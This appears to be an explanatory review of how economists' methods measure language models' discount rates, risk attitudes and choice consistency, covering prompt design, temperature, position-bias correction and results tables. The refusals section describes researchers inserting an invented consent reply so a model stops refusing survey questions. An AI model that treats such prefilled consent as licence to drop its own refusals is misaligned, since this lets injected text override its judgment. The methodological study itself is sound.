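# Measuring time preference and risk consistency in language models with the methods of experimental economics

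## Discount rates, risk attitudes and the meaning of consistency

Experimental economists study how people trade money against time and risk by offering them choices between sums of money and fitting a simple mathematical description to the answers. Researchers now put the same choices to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. They might ask a model whether it would rather have $100 today or $120 in a year. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) ask whether it would take a guaranteed $5 or gamble on a 10% chance of $100. The first choice measures patience, and the second measures attitude to risk, meaning how much money a chooser will give up, on average, for certainty.

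If a model takes the $100 today, we learn only that a 20% return is not enough to make it wait. It might wait for 25%, or it might refuse 200%. So experimenters vary the amounts until they find the indifference point, where the model chooses each option equally often. When they write that a model "prefers" an option, most mean only that it tends to choose it. Economists call this revealed preference, and it doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

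These measurements matter partly for practical reasons. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that people already use models to negotiate for them, to process the information behind lending decisions and to advise households on saving. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, cite Visa's plans for agents that buy things for customers and a report that JPMorgan Chase will use AI for shareholder votes. A user who asks an agent to invest some money "sensibly" has not said how much risk to take, so the choice depends on the model's default. If many users rely on the same few models, those defaults begin to affect whole markets.

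Social scientists use the same measurements for a different purpose, to check whether models used in place of human subjects choose as people do. A model that is more coherent than people is less suitable for that purpose, though someone delegating a pension to it would probably welcome the coherence.

### Discounting delayed money

The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which a chooser marks down delayed money. The discount factor, 1/(1+r), is what one unit received a year from now is worth today. A chooser who is indifferent between $100 today and $120 in a year has a discount rate of 20% and a discount factor of 0.83. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) instead defines the rate as minus the natural logarithm of the discount factor, and approximates it as one minus the factor. For this chooser the logarithm gives 18.2% and the approximation 16.7%, so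 the rates reported in two papers may differ by a few points because of the formula alone.

For longer delays, a discount curve gives the present value of one unit received after t years. The exponential curve is 1/(1+r)^t, so each additional year reduces the value by the same proportion. The hyperbolic curve is 1/(1+kt), where k sets the steepness, and each additional year reduces the value by a smaller proportion than the year before. The quasi-hyperbolic curve, also known as present bias, leaves money available now at full value and multiplies the exponential value of anything later by an extra factor β, giving β/(1+r)^t for any delay above zero. Cohen and colleagues draw it with β at 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.957 per period, a rate of about 4.5%. In the table, each period is one year.

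| Value today of $100 received in | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, r = 20% | $83 | $40 | $16 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 per year | $83 | $50 | $33 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, r = 4.5% | $67 | $56 | $45 |

The exponential and hyperbolic choosers look identical at one year but very different at ten. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* gives the hyperbolic curve's rate of decline at delay t as k/(1+kt). Here that rate falls from 20% a year at the start to under 7% after ten years. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser applies most of its discount at the start of the delay and is fairly patient afterwards.

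A falling discount rate can reverse a choice when both options are delayed equally. A hyperbolic chooser who values $115 in a year at $96 today will take $100 now instead. If both payments are pushed back by ten years, the same chooser values the $100 at $33 and the $115 at $36, and so prefers to wait for the larger sum. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes this kind of reversal as well documented. An exponential chooser never makes it, because the added delay shrinks the value of both sums in the same proportion. Cohen and colleagues show that, among models that apply one fixed discount function at every date, only the exponential guarantees that a plan made in advance still looks best when the day arrives. Economists call this property time consistency.

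A reversal is not necessarily a mistake. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, avoid "present bias" as a general label because "bias" implies a mistake. They mention a chooser who fears that the payer may default but does not know how likely that is. Each year without a default makes it more probable that the payer is reliable, so the sensible discount rate falls with delay and the choices look hyperbolic even without weakness of will.

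An older difficulty, which Ericson and Laibson trace to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1928, is that anyone who can borrow and lend at 5% should regard £1 now and £1.05 in a year as equal, however impatient they are to enjoy what money buys. Choices between dated payments therefore show how people discount money, not how they discount enjoyment. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues doubt that such choices measure time preference well even in people. A language model has no consumption to bring forward, so its discount rate is best read as a description of how it handles questions about money. That rate may partly reflect the interest rate the model treats as normal.

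### Lotteries and expected utility

In this literature, a lottery is a list of money outcomes with stated probabilities. Its expected value is the sum of each amount times its probability. A 10% chance of $100 has an expected value of $10, so a model that takes a sure $5 instead gives up $5 on average.

Expected utility theory allows for that choice. It replaces each amount of money x with a utility u(x), a number for how much the outcome is worth to the chooser, and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

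EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

In the theory, a chooser is risk averse if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, as Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Such a chooser will turn down some gambles whose expected value is higher than the sure alternative. If each extra dollar adds more utility than the one before, the chooser seeks risk.

To quantify this, researchers have to assume a shape for u. A common choice is the constant-relative-risk-aversion function, u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(x) = ln(x) when γ equals 1. The risk-aversion coefficient γ is zero for someone who cares only about expected value, positive for someone who avoids risk and negative for someone who seeks it. "Constant relative" means that multiplying every prize by ten doesn't change how the person ranks the lotteries.

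The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the chooser values as much as the lottery. For the 10% chance of $100, it is $10 when γ is 0, $5 when γ is about 0.23 and $1 when γ is 0.5. If the theory holds, an experimenter who sees someone take the sure $5 can therefore infer only that γ is above about 0.23. A price list, which is an ordered table of such choices, narrows the range. Tak and colleagues write the same function as x^ρ, where ρ is 1−γ. They found that ρ was close to 1 for the small open model Qwen3-4B when it reasoned before answering, which means it showed almost no risk aversion.

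The coefficient estimated from $5 questions is a poor guide to what a model would do with somebody's retirement savings. Stefánsson reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who maximise the expected utility of their total wealth. Suppose such a person would always refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $105, however rich they were. Then they must also refuse a coin flip that risks $2,000, whatever the prize. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so ordinary caution over small bets cannot come from the declining value of each extra dollar alone.

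### The four axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified expected utility theory by proving that it follows from four simpler conditions, or axioms, on a chooser's preferences between lotteries.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry notes that if preference just means choice, and the chooser has to choose, this condition holds automatically. A prompt that permits only "A" or "B" therefore cannot test completeness in the usual sense.

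Transitivity requires that a chooser who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. The standard defence is the money pump. A chooser who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and who starts with A, swaps A for B, swaps B for C, then pays a dollar to swap C for A. It now has what it started with, minus a dollar, and the other party can repeat the trades. For an AI agent, the dollar comes out of the user's account, which is why Buchanan and Foster treat cyclic preferences as an economic liability.

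Continuity requires that if a chooser ranks three lotteries as best, middling and worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one. This rules out any outcome so terrible that no odds could make the risk of it acceptable. Stefánsson observes that many people say they would never risk death for £10, yet they would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note.

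Independence is the most criticized condition. If a chooser prefers lottery L to lottery M, it should also prefer a coin flip that gives L on heads to one that gives M on heads, provided tails gives the same outcome in both. That shared outcome should not affect the choice. Many people break this rule when choosing from pairs of lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, and some philosophers think doing so can be rational.

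A chooser satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries as if by expected utility. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to ask whether a model gets more utility from $100 than a person does. The coefficient γ does not depend on either, so researchers can compare it across choosers.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

What a model prefers, whether its choices fit any stable preference, and whether they fit expected utility theory are separate questions, and a paper that answers one can seem to have answered the others.

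Impatience is one of a model's preferences. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) found that the models they analysed for time discounting, including GPT-4, discounted delayed money more steeply than people do, and they called this behaviour largely irrational. They also conceded that there is no agreed rational discount rate, which seems to undercut their judgement. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) later reported less steep discounting than in people, with k at 0.0016 for a Claude model and a Gemini model on a standard questionnaire, against 0.013 for a human control group. Neither result shows an error, because a high r or a high γ is a taste that a chooser can hold with perfect consistency.

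A cycle of preferences is different because no ranking of the options, whether patient or impatient, cautious or bold, could produce it. No ranking could explain a model that switches its choice when the experimenter swaps the labels on two options, either. For choices under a budget, economists use a more general test, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), to check whether any utility function could explain the answers.

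Expected utility theory requires more than a stable ranking. A chooser who always takes the lottery with the best worst outcome has a complete and transitive ranking, and nobody could pump it for money. But the ranking violates continuity, because a mixture with even a tiny chance of the worst prize ranks no higher than that prize, and no utility function makes the chooser an expected utility maximiser. Hyperbolic discounting is a comparable case in choices over time. On any given day the chooser has a consistent ranking of dated sums, and inconsistency arises only when the ranking shifts as the dates draw near.

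Buchanan and Foster's results show that a model can pass one test of consistency and fail another. They tested twelve models that were publicly available in June 2026, none of which reasoned before answering, on choices between investment portfolios. Every model was risk averse, and transitivity scores were at or near the maximum. But the value a model gave an option could change when the option was moved to another place in the menu, or when a third asset was added that was plainly worse than both of the others. They call the effect of the added asset a violation of the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which, despite the name, is a separate condition from the independence axiom above.

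Tak and colleagues are much more critical of models that answer without reasoning, which often failed basic requirements of rationality in their tests. Both papers can be right because their tests differ. Buchanan and Foster's portfolios differ only in expected return and its spread, while Tak and colleagues used a broader set of questions on all four axioms. A model that chooses consistently from one kind of menu may not do so from another.

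Differences in ability can also be mistaken for differences in preference. A model that cannot work out that 10% of $100 is $10 will give answers that look like a risk attitude but mostly reflect bad arithmetic. Fish and colleagues therefore report a competency score alongside their scores for the trade-off and its coherence. The competency score measures how well the model does on the same or a similar task with one clear objective.

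### Tokens, logits and temperature

Repeated answers to one question often differ, and with language models part of the reason is mechanical. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random from them:

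P(i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose the only possible answers are "A" and "B", and the logit of "A" is higher by 1. The model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of "A" answers approaches 100%. A hundred identical answers at temperature zero could therefore reflect only a very slight preference.

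Buchanan and Foster show that the softmax formula is the one the economist Daniel McFadden used in the 1970s to describe human choice, with logits in place of utilities and the temperature setting the size of the random part. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices. In an open-weight model, which anyone can inspect, researchers can read the logits for "A" and "B" directly. The companies behind most of the leading commercial models hide the logits, so researchers ask those models the same question many times and count the answers.

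## How to put a money choice to a language model

Because a money choice reaches a model as text, the experimenter has to specify who is choosing and what format the answer should take, as well as the amounts, and decide how to handle answers that contain no choice. Studies of models have few shared conventions for this. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed twelve published studies and found that three set the temperature to 0, five set it to 1, and the rest did something else or tried several values.

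Wang and colleagues then tested several of these decisions on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the first experiment, a model played 25 rounds with changing returns, each time dividing 100 points between two assets, only one of which would pay out. In a second version, it divided the points between itself and someone else. They scored each set of 25 answers on Afriat's efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when some utility function could explain every choice. The second experiment used short games, such as deciding how many of 100 boxes to open when one of them hides a bomb that destroys the winnings. They changed one feature of the prompt at a time and ran each version 100 times per model. All four models are now old, so the results are better evidence of which decisions can matter than of how much they matter today.

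### Whose choice it is

Most interfaces split a prompt into a system message, which holds standing instructions, and a user message, which holds the question. If the model is to act as a particular person, the description (the persona) normally goes in the system message.

The natural way to learn what an agent does when its user has left a trade-off open is to ask the model for its own choice. Buchanan and Foster, for example, ask about "your annual financial portfolio" and name no other chooser. If the model is to act as a financial adviser, it makes more sense to describe a client and ask what the model would choose for them, though the answer then mixes the model's default with its guess about the client. Researchers who want a stand-in for human subjects tell the model that it is a survey participant or, as Wang and colleagues did, a "human decision maker".

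These framings can produce different certainty equivalents. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a choice between a 50/50 gamble worth ten tokens on average and a sure number of tokens, and varied who would receive the tokens. The table gives some of the results. Because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, a risk-neutral model's measured certainty equivalent is about 9.5 rather than 10.

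| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models made different choices depending on who would receive the money, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a human. That may be sensible, since most people are risk averse. But someone who measured Kimi K3 only on its "own" choices would underestimate how cautiously it would invest for a client.

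More detailed personas have less predictable effects. Wang and colleagues varied gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. These traits did not change the efficiency index, but they produced significant differences in 36% of the comparisons in the games, and occupation had the largest effect. They recommend leaving personas out unless the research question needs them. One of their reasons is that a model given an identity tends to answer as outsiders describe that group, since people rarely state their own demographics in the text that models learn from. A persona can also reveal which answer is expected. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later payments when the prompt was future-oriented, but only partly adapted their choices to a person's identity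 or location.

The same problem can arise with incentives. Wang and colleagues advise stating a payment rule, as in human experiments, even though nobody pays the model. Their investment prompt asked for solutions that "maximize your payoff", which a model could easily take as an instruction to maximise expected value. Dropping both the rule and that phrase barely changed the efficiency index, but the index measures consistency and could miss a change in risk attitude. Mikaelson and colleagues, who did measure risk attitude, told models that the tokens could be exchanged for something, such as computing power for an AI or $10 each for a person. Eight of the nine models responded, nearly always by becoming more cautious. An experimenter looking for a default attitude should therefore keep the description of the stakes fixed and leave out any advice on what to maximise.

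### The form of the answer

The most restrictive format limits the model's answer to a single token. Buchanan and Foster end their prompt with "I choose Option", so that a label is the natural next token. This makes the answer easy to read and gives direct access to the probabilities of the labels, but it also prevents the model from writing out any calculation first. The format suits a model that will answer immediately in use, but it is a poor guide to the choices of an agent that writes several paragraphs before it trades.

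Wang and colleagues recommend free answers wherever the task allows them. When they replaced free allocation with a list of 21 options, the efficiency index in the investment task fell from 0.95 to 0.85 for Llama and from 0.98 to 0.90 for Qwen, while the two larger models stayed at 1.00. In the games, the list significantly changed 55% of the comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that a list may call up test questions from the training data or let a model infer the purpose of the experiment. Their advice mainly concerns tasks that ask for an amount, because a choice between two dated payments has only two answers in any format.

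Asking for reasoning before the choice lets the model do the arithmetic first, and many current models reason unless told otherwise. One prompt in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) offers $100 today or $110 tomorrow and asks for a choice, a confidence level and an explanation, in that order. Because a model writes from left to right, the explanation comes too late to influence the choice, though any reasoning the model did beforehand still can. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) put the explanation first in one version of their study and then queried GPT-4 again to extract its decision.

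Reasoning can change a model's preference as well as the noise in its answers. In the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, early OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking, probably because they could then work out the expected value. Quick and reasoned answers are both real behaviour, but they should be treated as separate conditions and not averaged together. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses one condition for a bare "now" or "later" and another that allows up to 200 tokens of reasoning.

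A prompt can also permit the answer "no preference". Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of answers were one of these two, so a forced choice would have produced many preferences that the models did not otherwise express. By contrast, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that when models had a neutral option but still gave a definite answer, the pattern of those answers closely resembled that of their forced choices. Its questions were about social bias, and neither result shows how a neutral option would affect choices about money.

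A model that is forced to choose between two alternatives can still show indifference by splitting its answers evenly between them. If the menu includes an "indifferent" option, the system message must not also require the model to pick one of the two alternatives. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) avoids this contradiction by using a separate system message for such questions.

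### Refusals

Wang and colleagues count an answer as invalid if the model refuses, ignores the required format or breaks the rules of the task, for example by allocating 110 points out of 100. Early chat models sometimes replied that, as AIs, they could not take part in surveys. Refusals remain a problem, since Mikaelson and colleagues report very high rates for Claude Opus 5.5.

Goli and Singh got around refusals by writing the model's consent themselves. The interface they used kept no memory between calls, so they had to send the whole conversation each time and could edit it. Before every question, they included a request that the model act as a survey participant and an invented reply in which it agreed to choose option (1) or (2). As they acknowledge, this method samples the model's choices conditional on its having agreed to take part. It therefore cannot show how often a real user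 would have met a refusal.

Studies more commonly discard invalid answers and keep asking until they have enough valid ones. This is harmless if refusals are unrelated to the choice, but a model may well refuse more often when the gamble is large. Suppose that 100 queries give 30 risky choices, 50 safe ones and 20 refusals. The risky share among valid answers is 37.5%, but the true share could be anywhere from 30%, if every refusal replaced a safe choice, to 50%, if every refusal replaced a risky one. Readers can work out this range only if the study reports the number of refusals, and just four of the twelve studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed gave the proportion of invalid answers.

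### Sessions and repeats

Goli and Singh reset the conversation before every question, and Buchanan and Foster also used isolated sessions, so no answer could influence the next. Wang and colleagues recommend a running conversation for tasks with several questions, because human participants remember earlier rounds too. But earlier answers then become part of the prompt, and a model may look consistent because it has copied them. This makes a consistency score from one long conversation hard to compare with a score from separate sessions.

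Putting all the questions into one prompt is cheaper, but it can make small models' choices less consistent. In the investment task, it lowered Qwen's efficiency index from 0.98 to 0.74 and Llama's from 0.95 to 0.84, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were almost unaffected. Larger models can also be sensitive to the format. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for a gamble worth ten tokens shifted by as much as 1.46 tokens depending on whether eleven sure amounts were presented together or one at a time.

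When each repeat runs in a separate session, the answers behave like flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If the model picks each of two options half the time, 20 repeats will usually give a share between 30% and 70% for either option, and 100 repeats a share between 40% and 60%. This uncertainty is greatest near the indifference point. Buchanan and Foster mostly asked each question 20 to 50 times when they had to count answers, and Mikaelson and colleagues asked 50 times. These numbers are workable because a curve fitted through many questions averages out much of the error. But even a thousand answers to one prompt don't show how the model would respond to a different wording, so beyond a certain point it is better to use the queries on new wordings.

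A choice share also can't be interpreted without knowing the temperature. Wang and colleagues found that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no difference to the efficiency index, and they recommend each provider's default. The defaults were 1 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3, at which a logit gap of 1 would produce shares of 73% and 97%, respectively. Their advice therefore works for consistency scores, but comparing shares between models requires a common temperature. Buchanan and Foster use 1, which leaves the logits unchanged in the softmax formula. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* warns that its results, obtained by always taking the top token, may not hold for sampled answers.

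Wang and colleagues also suggest fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draw, if the provider allows it. Each repeat of a question then needs its own recorded seed, because reusing a seed tends to produce the same answer.

Logits make repeats unnecessary, since a single pass through the model gives the exact probability of each label. A label can be written as several different tokens, such as "A" with and without a space in front, so Buchanan and Foster add their probabilities. They also check how much probability falls outside the menu, which was about a quarter for Llama 3.1 70B. The method works directly only when the label is the first thing the model writes. If the model reasons first, the probability of "A" depends on what that reasoning contains, so the experimenter has to sample many complete answers and count how often each label is chosen.

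### Position bias and its correction

A model may favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. The traditional remedy is counterbalancing, which means asking each question equally often in both orders. Goli and Singh did this and pooled the answers. Buchanan and Foster went further and estimated what the model would choose without the bias.

Their correction uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. For two labels this equals the logit gap at a temperature of 1. They assume that being "A" adds the same bonus to the log-odds in both layouts, while the preference between the options changes sign when the options swap labels. Half the difference between the two layouts then leaves only the preference:

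Δz = ½ (Δu − Δu_swapped)

Here Δu is the log-odds of "A" over "B" in the first layout and Δu_swapped is the same quantity after the swap. Suppose the choice is between a risky and a safe option:

| | Risky option labelled A | Risky option labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering "A" | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds of "A" | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Probability of choosing the risky option | 0.90 | 0.40 |

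Half the difference between 2.20 and 0.41 is 0.90. Converting this back with 1/(1+e^(−0.90)) gives a corrected probability of 0.71 for the risky option. Averaging the two shares in the bottom row gives 0.65 instead. The bonus for being "A" is half the sum of 2.20 and 0.41, or 1.30.

The average is the right figure for predicting how often the model would take the risk if the order were random. As a measure of preference, it is too close to 0.5, and the error grows with the bias. With the same preference and a bonus of 5, the average would be 0.51, but the corrected figure would still be 0.71.

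The formula often fails with counted answers, because 20 identical answers out of 20 have infinite log-odds. For such data, Buchanan and Foster describe fitting one curve to the answers from all the questions, with a constant term that accounts for the average advantage of "A".

Swapping the options changes both their labels and their positions, so this correction removes both effects without showing how much each contributes. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values, reviews earlier work and reports that researchers agree option bias is substantial but disagree on its direction. Some of the studies it reviews attribute the bias more to labels than to positions. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), however, models choosing from very long lists still favoured early positions after the experimenters reversed the numbering, which suggests that position matters. The distinction rarely matters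 for a two-option money question if the experimenter runs both layouts.

Recent models seem less prone to position bias. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models picked the first of two options between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three leaned towards the second. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a stronger position bias in humans than in AI agents. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to exam questions between four positions. When the models answered directly, accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and by 3.6 for GPT-5.2. The paper describes models trained to reason at length as nearly immune.

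When a model knows the answer to an exam question, though, position has a large logit gap to overcome, but the gap is almost zero for money choices near the indifference point. Buchanan and Foster found that position never decided the choice when one portfolio was plainly better, but decided 42% of choices between portfolios of roughly equal value. Asking for reasoning made the bias larger in all four small models they tried, whereas Li and colleagues saw an improvement for most models on exam questions. Good exam results therefore don't justify skipping counterbalancing in a preference experiment.

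### Wording and format in current models

In the most thorough recent check, Mikaelson and colleagues put the same token gamble to four frontier models in many versions. In 37 they reworded the gamble without changing its content, and in 31 they added a sentence that should make no difference, such as a remark that a financial advisor would review the answer. They also varied the response format, the order of the options and whether they asked the questions together or separately. The table shows how far each change moved the certainty equivalent, in tokens. The wording figures leave out the most extreme fifth of the results.

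| Model | Rewording | Extra sentence | Option order | Response format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 has the largest spread of the four models, which makes it the least stable, although the paper's text calls it the most stable. Testing a single wording would be enough to describe the other three on this gamble, but for Opus 5 the result could be off by almost a tenth of the gamble's expected value.

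Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the other three are so steady because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and pick the larger number, which gives the same answer however the question is put. If so, the stability comes from the method of calculation and may disappear when the question no longer looks like a sum. Results from the researchers' more realistic scenarios only partly fit this explanation. Cautious answers varied a lot when the prompt left the consequences of a bad outcome vague, but hardly varied when it named a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, perhaps because the models then had another clear rule to follow.

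Question wording needs more care with small models. When Buchanan and Foster rewrote their portfolio question in a compact layout, their estimate of Llama 3.1 8B's risk-aversion coefficient fell from 0.0091, which indicates clear risk aversion, to 0.0002, which indicates almost none. The estimate for the larger Gemma 4 31B stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across all three wordings. Time preferences may be less sensitive to the prompt, since Fish and colleagues found that 36 prompt variants had little effect on patience scores. Researchers cannot know in advance how much wording will matter for their own model and question, so they should include at least a few rewordings.

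### What a study must report

To repeat a measurement, another researcher needs the following:

- The exact model version and the dates of the queries. A name such as "gemini-flash-lite-latest", which Buchanan and Foster list for one of their models, may later lead to a different model.
- The full system and user messages in every wording, including any reply that the experimenter wrote on the model's behalf.
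- Whether the model reasoned before answering, and whether the experimenter or the provider's default decided this.
- The temperature, any other sampling settings, and the seeds if the provider accepts them.
- Whether each question had its own session, and what earlier text the model could see if it did not.
- The number of different questions and the number of repeats of each, or a statement that the probabilities come from logits.
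- The order and labels of the options, with results for each layout before any correction.
- The number of refusals and other invalid answers for each question, and what the researchers did with them.

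## Estimating a discount rate from sooner-or-later choices

After asking a model thousands of sooner-or-later questions, the experimenter has to estimate a single discount rate from the answers. A model that followed a fixed rate without error would refuse every later sum up to some amount and accept every sum above it, and the switching amount would give the rate. Real answers also contain choice noise, meaning variation that no fixed preference explains. Fish and colleagues find the noiseless chooser whose answers differ least from the model's. Goli and Singh include the noise in their equation and estimate its size along with the rate.

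### The best-fitting step

Fish and colleagues call their patience test a litmus test, meaning that it measures how a model handles a trade-off with no single correct answer. The model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and must write out its reasoning before it answers. The test uses four delays, each with its own set of later sums.

| Delay | Later sums offered | Number of sums | Matching discount rates (r) |
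|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.10 to $105 | 50 | 1.2% to 80% |
| 6 months | $100.50 to $115 | 30 | 1.0% to 32% |
| 1 year | $101 to $120 | 20 | 1% to 20% |
| 5 years | $111 to $250 | 140 | 2.1% to 20% |

Each model answers each question 20 times, half of them with the options swapped, for a total of 4,800 answers. For each delay, the answers form a curve showing how often the model chose to wait at each amount. A model that chose without noise would produce a step, waiting 0% of the time at amounts below its indifference point and 100% of the time above it. For every rate from 0% to 20%, in increments of 0.1 percentage points, Fish and colleagues draw the step that the rate implies and measure its distance from the model's curve. The rate with the smallest distance is the litmus score, and one minus that distance is the reliability score.

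A hypothetical model answering the one-year questions never waits for $105 or less. It waits in 4 of 20 repeats at $106, in 8 at $107 and in 18 at $108, and it always waits for $109 or more. The table shows how far these shares are from three possible steps.

| Position of the step | Error at $106 | Error at $107 | Error at $108 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between $106 and $107 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
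| Between $107 and $108 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Between $108 and $109 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The best step lies between $107 and $108. Dividing its total error of 0.7 by the 20 sums offered gives a distance of 0.035 and a reliability of 0.965. Fish and colleagues use continuous compounding, under which $100 grows to 100 × e^(rate × years). $107 and $108 therefore correspond to annual rates of ln(1.07) and ln(1.08), or about 6.8% and 7.7%.

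Their formula is a little finer than this count. It joins the points of the curve with straight lines, measures the area between the curve and the step, and divides by the width of the range, $19. The area is smallest at $107.20, where the curve crosses 50%, and the reliability is 0.959. The nearest rate in the search is 7.0%, which is a discount rate r of about 7.2% with yearly compounding.

The published score is the single rate that fits the answers best on average across all four delays. A model whose rate changes with the delay therefore gets a lower reliability, even if it answers consistently at each delay. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a reliability of 0.84 overall but at least 0.89 at each delay. The one-month answers also have little influence on the published rate, because raising the rate by one point moves the step across less than 2% of the range at one month, compared with more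 than 5% at one year.

Reliability is easy to misread because a model that answers at random scores 0.5, not 0, and one that ignores the amounts can score even higher. For example, if a model waits 22% of the time whatever the one-year offer is, the closest step never rises within the range, so the distance is 0.22 and the reliability is 0.78. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.81 at one year. That may well reflect a real but noisy discount rate, but only the curve can show whether the model waited more often when the offer was larger.

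The competency score measures whether a model can do the calculation. Fish and colleagues add a sentence giving the user's annual interest rate, then offer the four sums closest to the indifference point that this rate implies. With a rate of 7% and a delay of one year, that point is $107.25, so the model should refuse $106 and $107 and accept $108 and $109. All 15 models tested were right at least 94% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97, which suggests that its answers in the main test were noisy because it lacked a settled rate, not because its arithmetic was bad.

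### Results for sixteen models

Fish and colleagues tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The table gives their continuously compounded rates and the equivalent values of r.

| Model | Answers collected | Published rate | r | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Sep–Dec 2025 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 0.94 |
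| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sep–Dec 2025 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | Sep–Dec 2025 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Jan 2026 | 5.3% | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sep–Dec 2025 | 5.4% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Sep–Dec 2025 | 5.5% | 5.7% | 0.82 |
| Grok 3 Beta | Jan 2026 | 5.9% | 6.1% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | Dec 2024–Mar 2025 | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Sep–Dec 2025 | 6.8% | 7.0% | 0.91 |
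| Claude 4 Sonnet | Sep–Dec 2025 | 6.9% | 7.1% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Dec 2024–Mar 2025 | 7.4% | 7.7% | 0.75 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Sep–Dec 2025 | 7.5% | 7.8% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Sep–Dec 2025 | 11.3% | 12.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Dec 2024–Mar 2025 | 11.4% | 12.1% | 0.80 |

Fourteen of the 16 models have a discount rate r between 3.9% and 7.8%. Newer models tended to be more reliable, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in reliability (R² = 0.52). Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the newest, is an exception because its rate depends so much on the delay. The table covers models from 2025, all now well behind the best public models, so it is a weak guide to the defaults of current agents.

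To check that the scores did not depend on details of the prompt, Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names and repeated the test on six models. Their design section gives the delay as one month, but their results section gives it as one year. One year must be right, because they report a score of 12.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview without a name, which matches its one-year score and not its one-month score of 24.8%.

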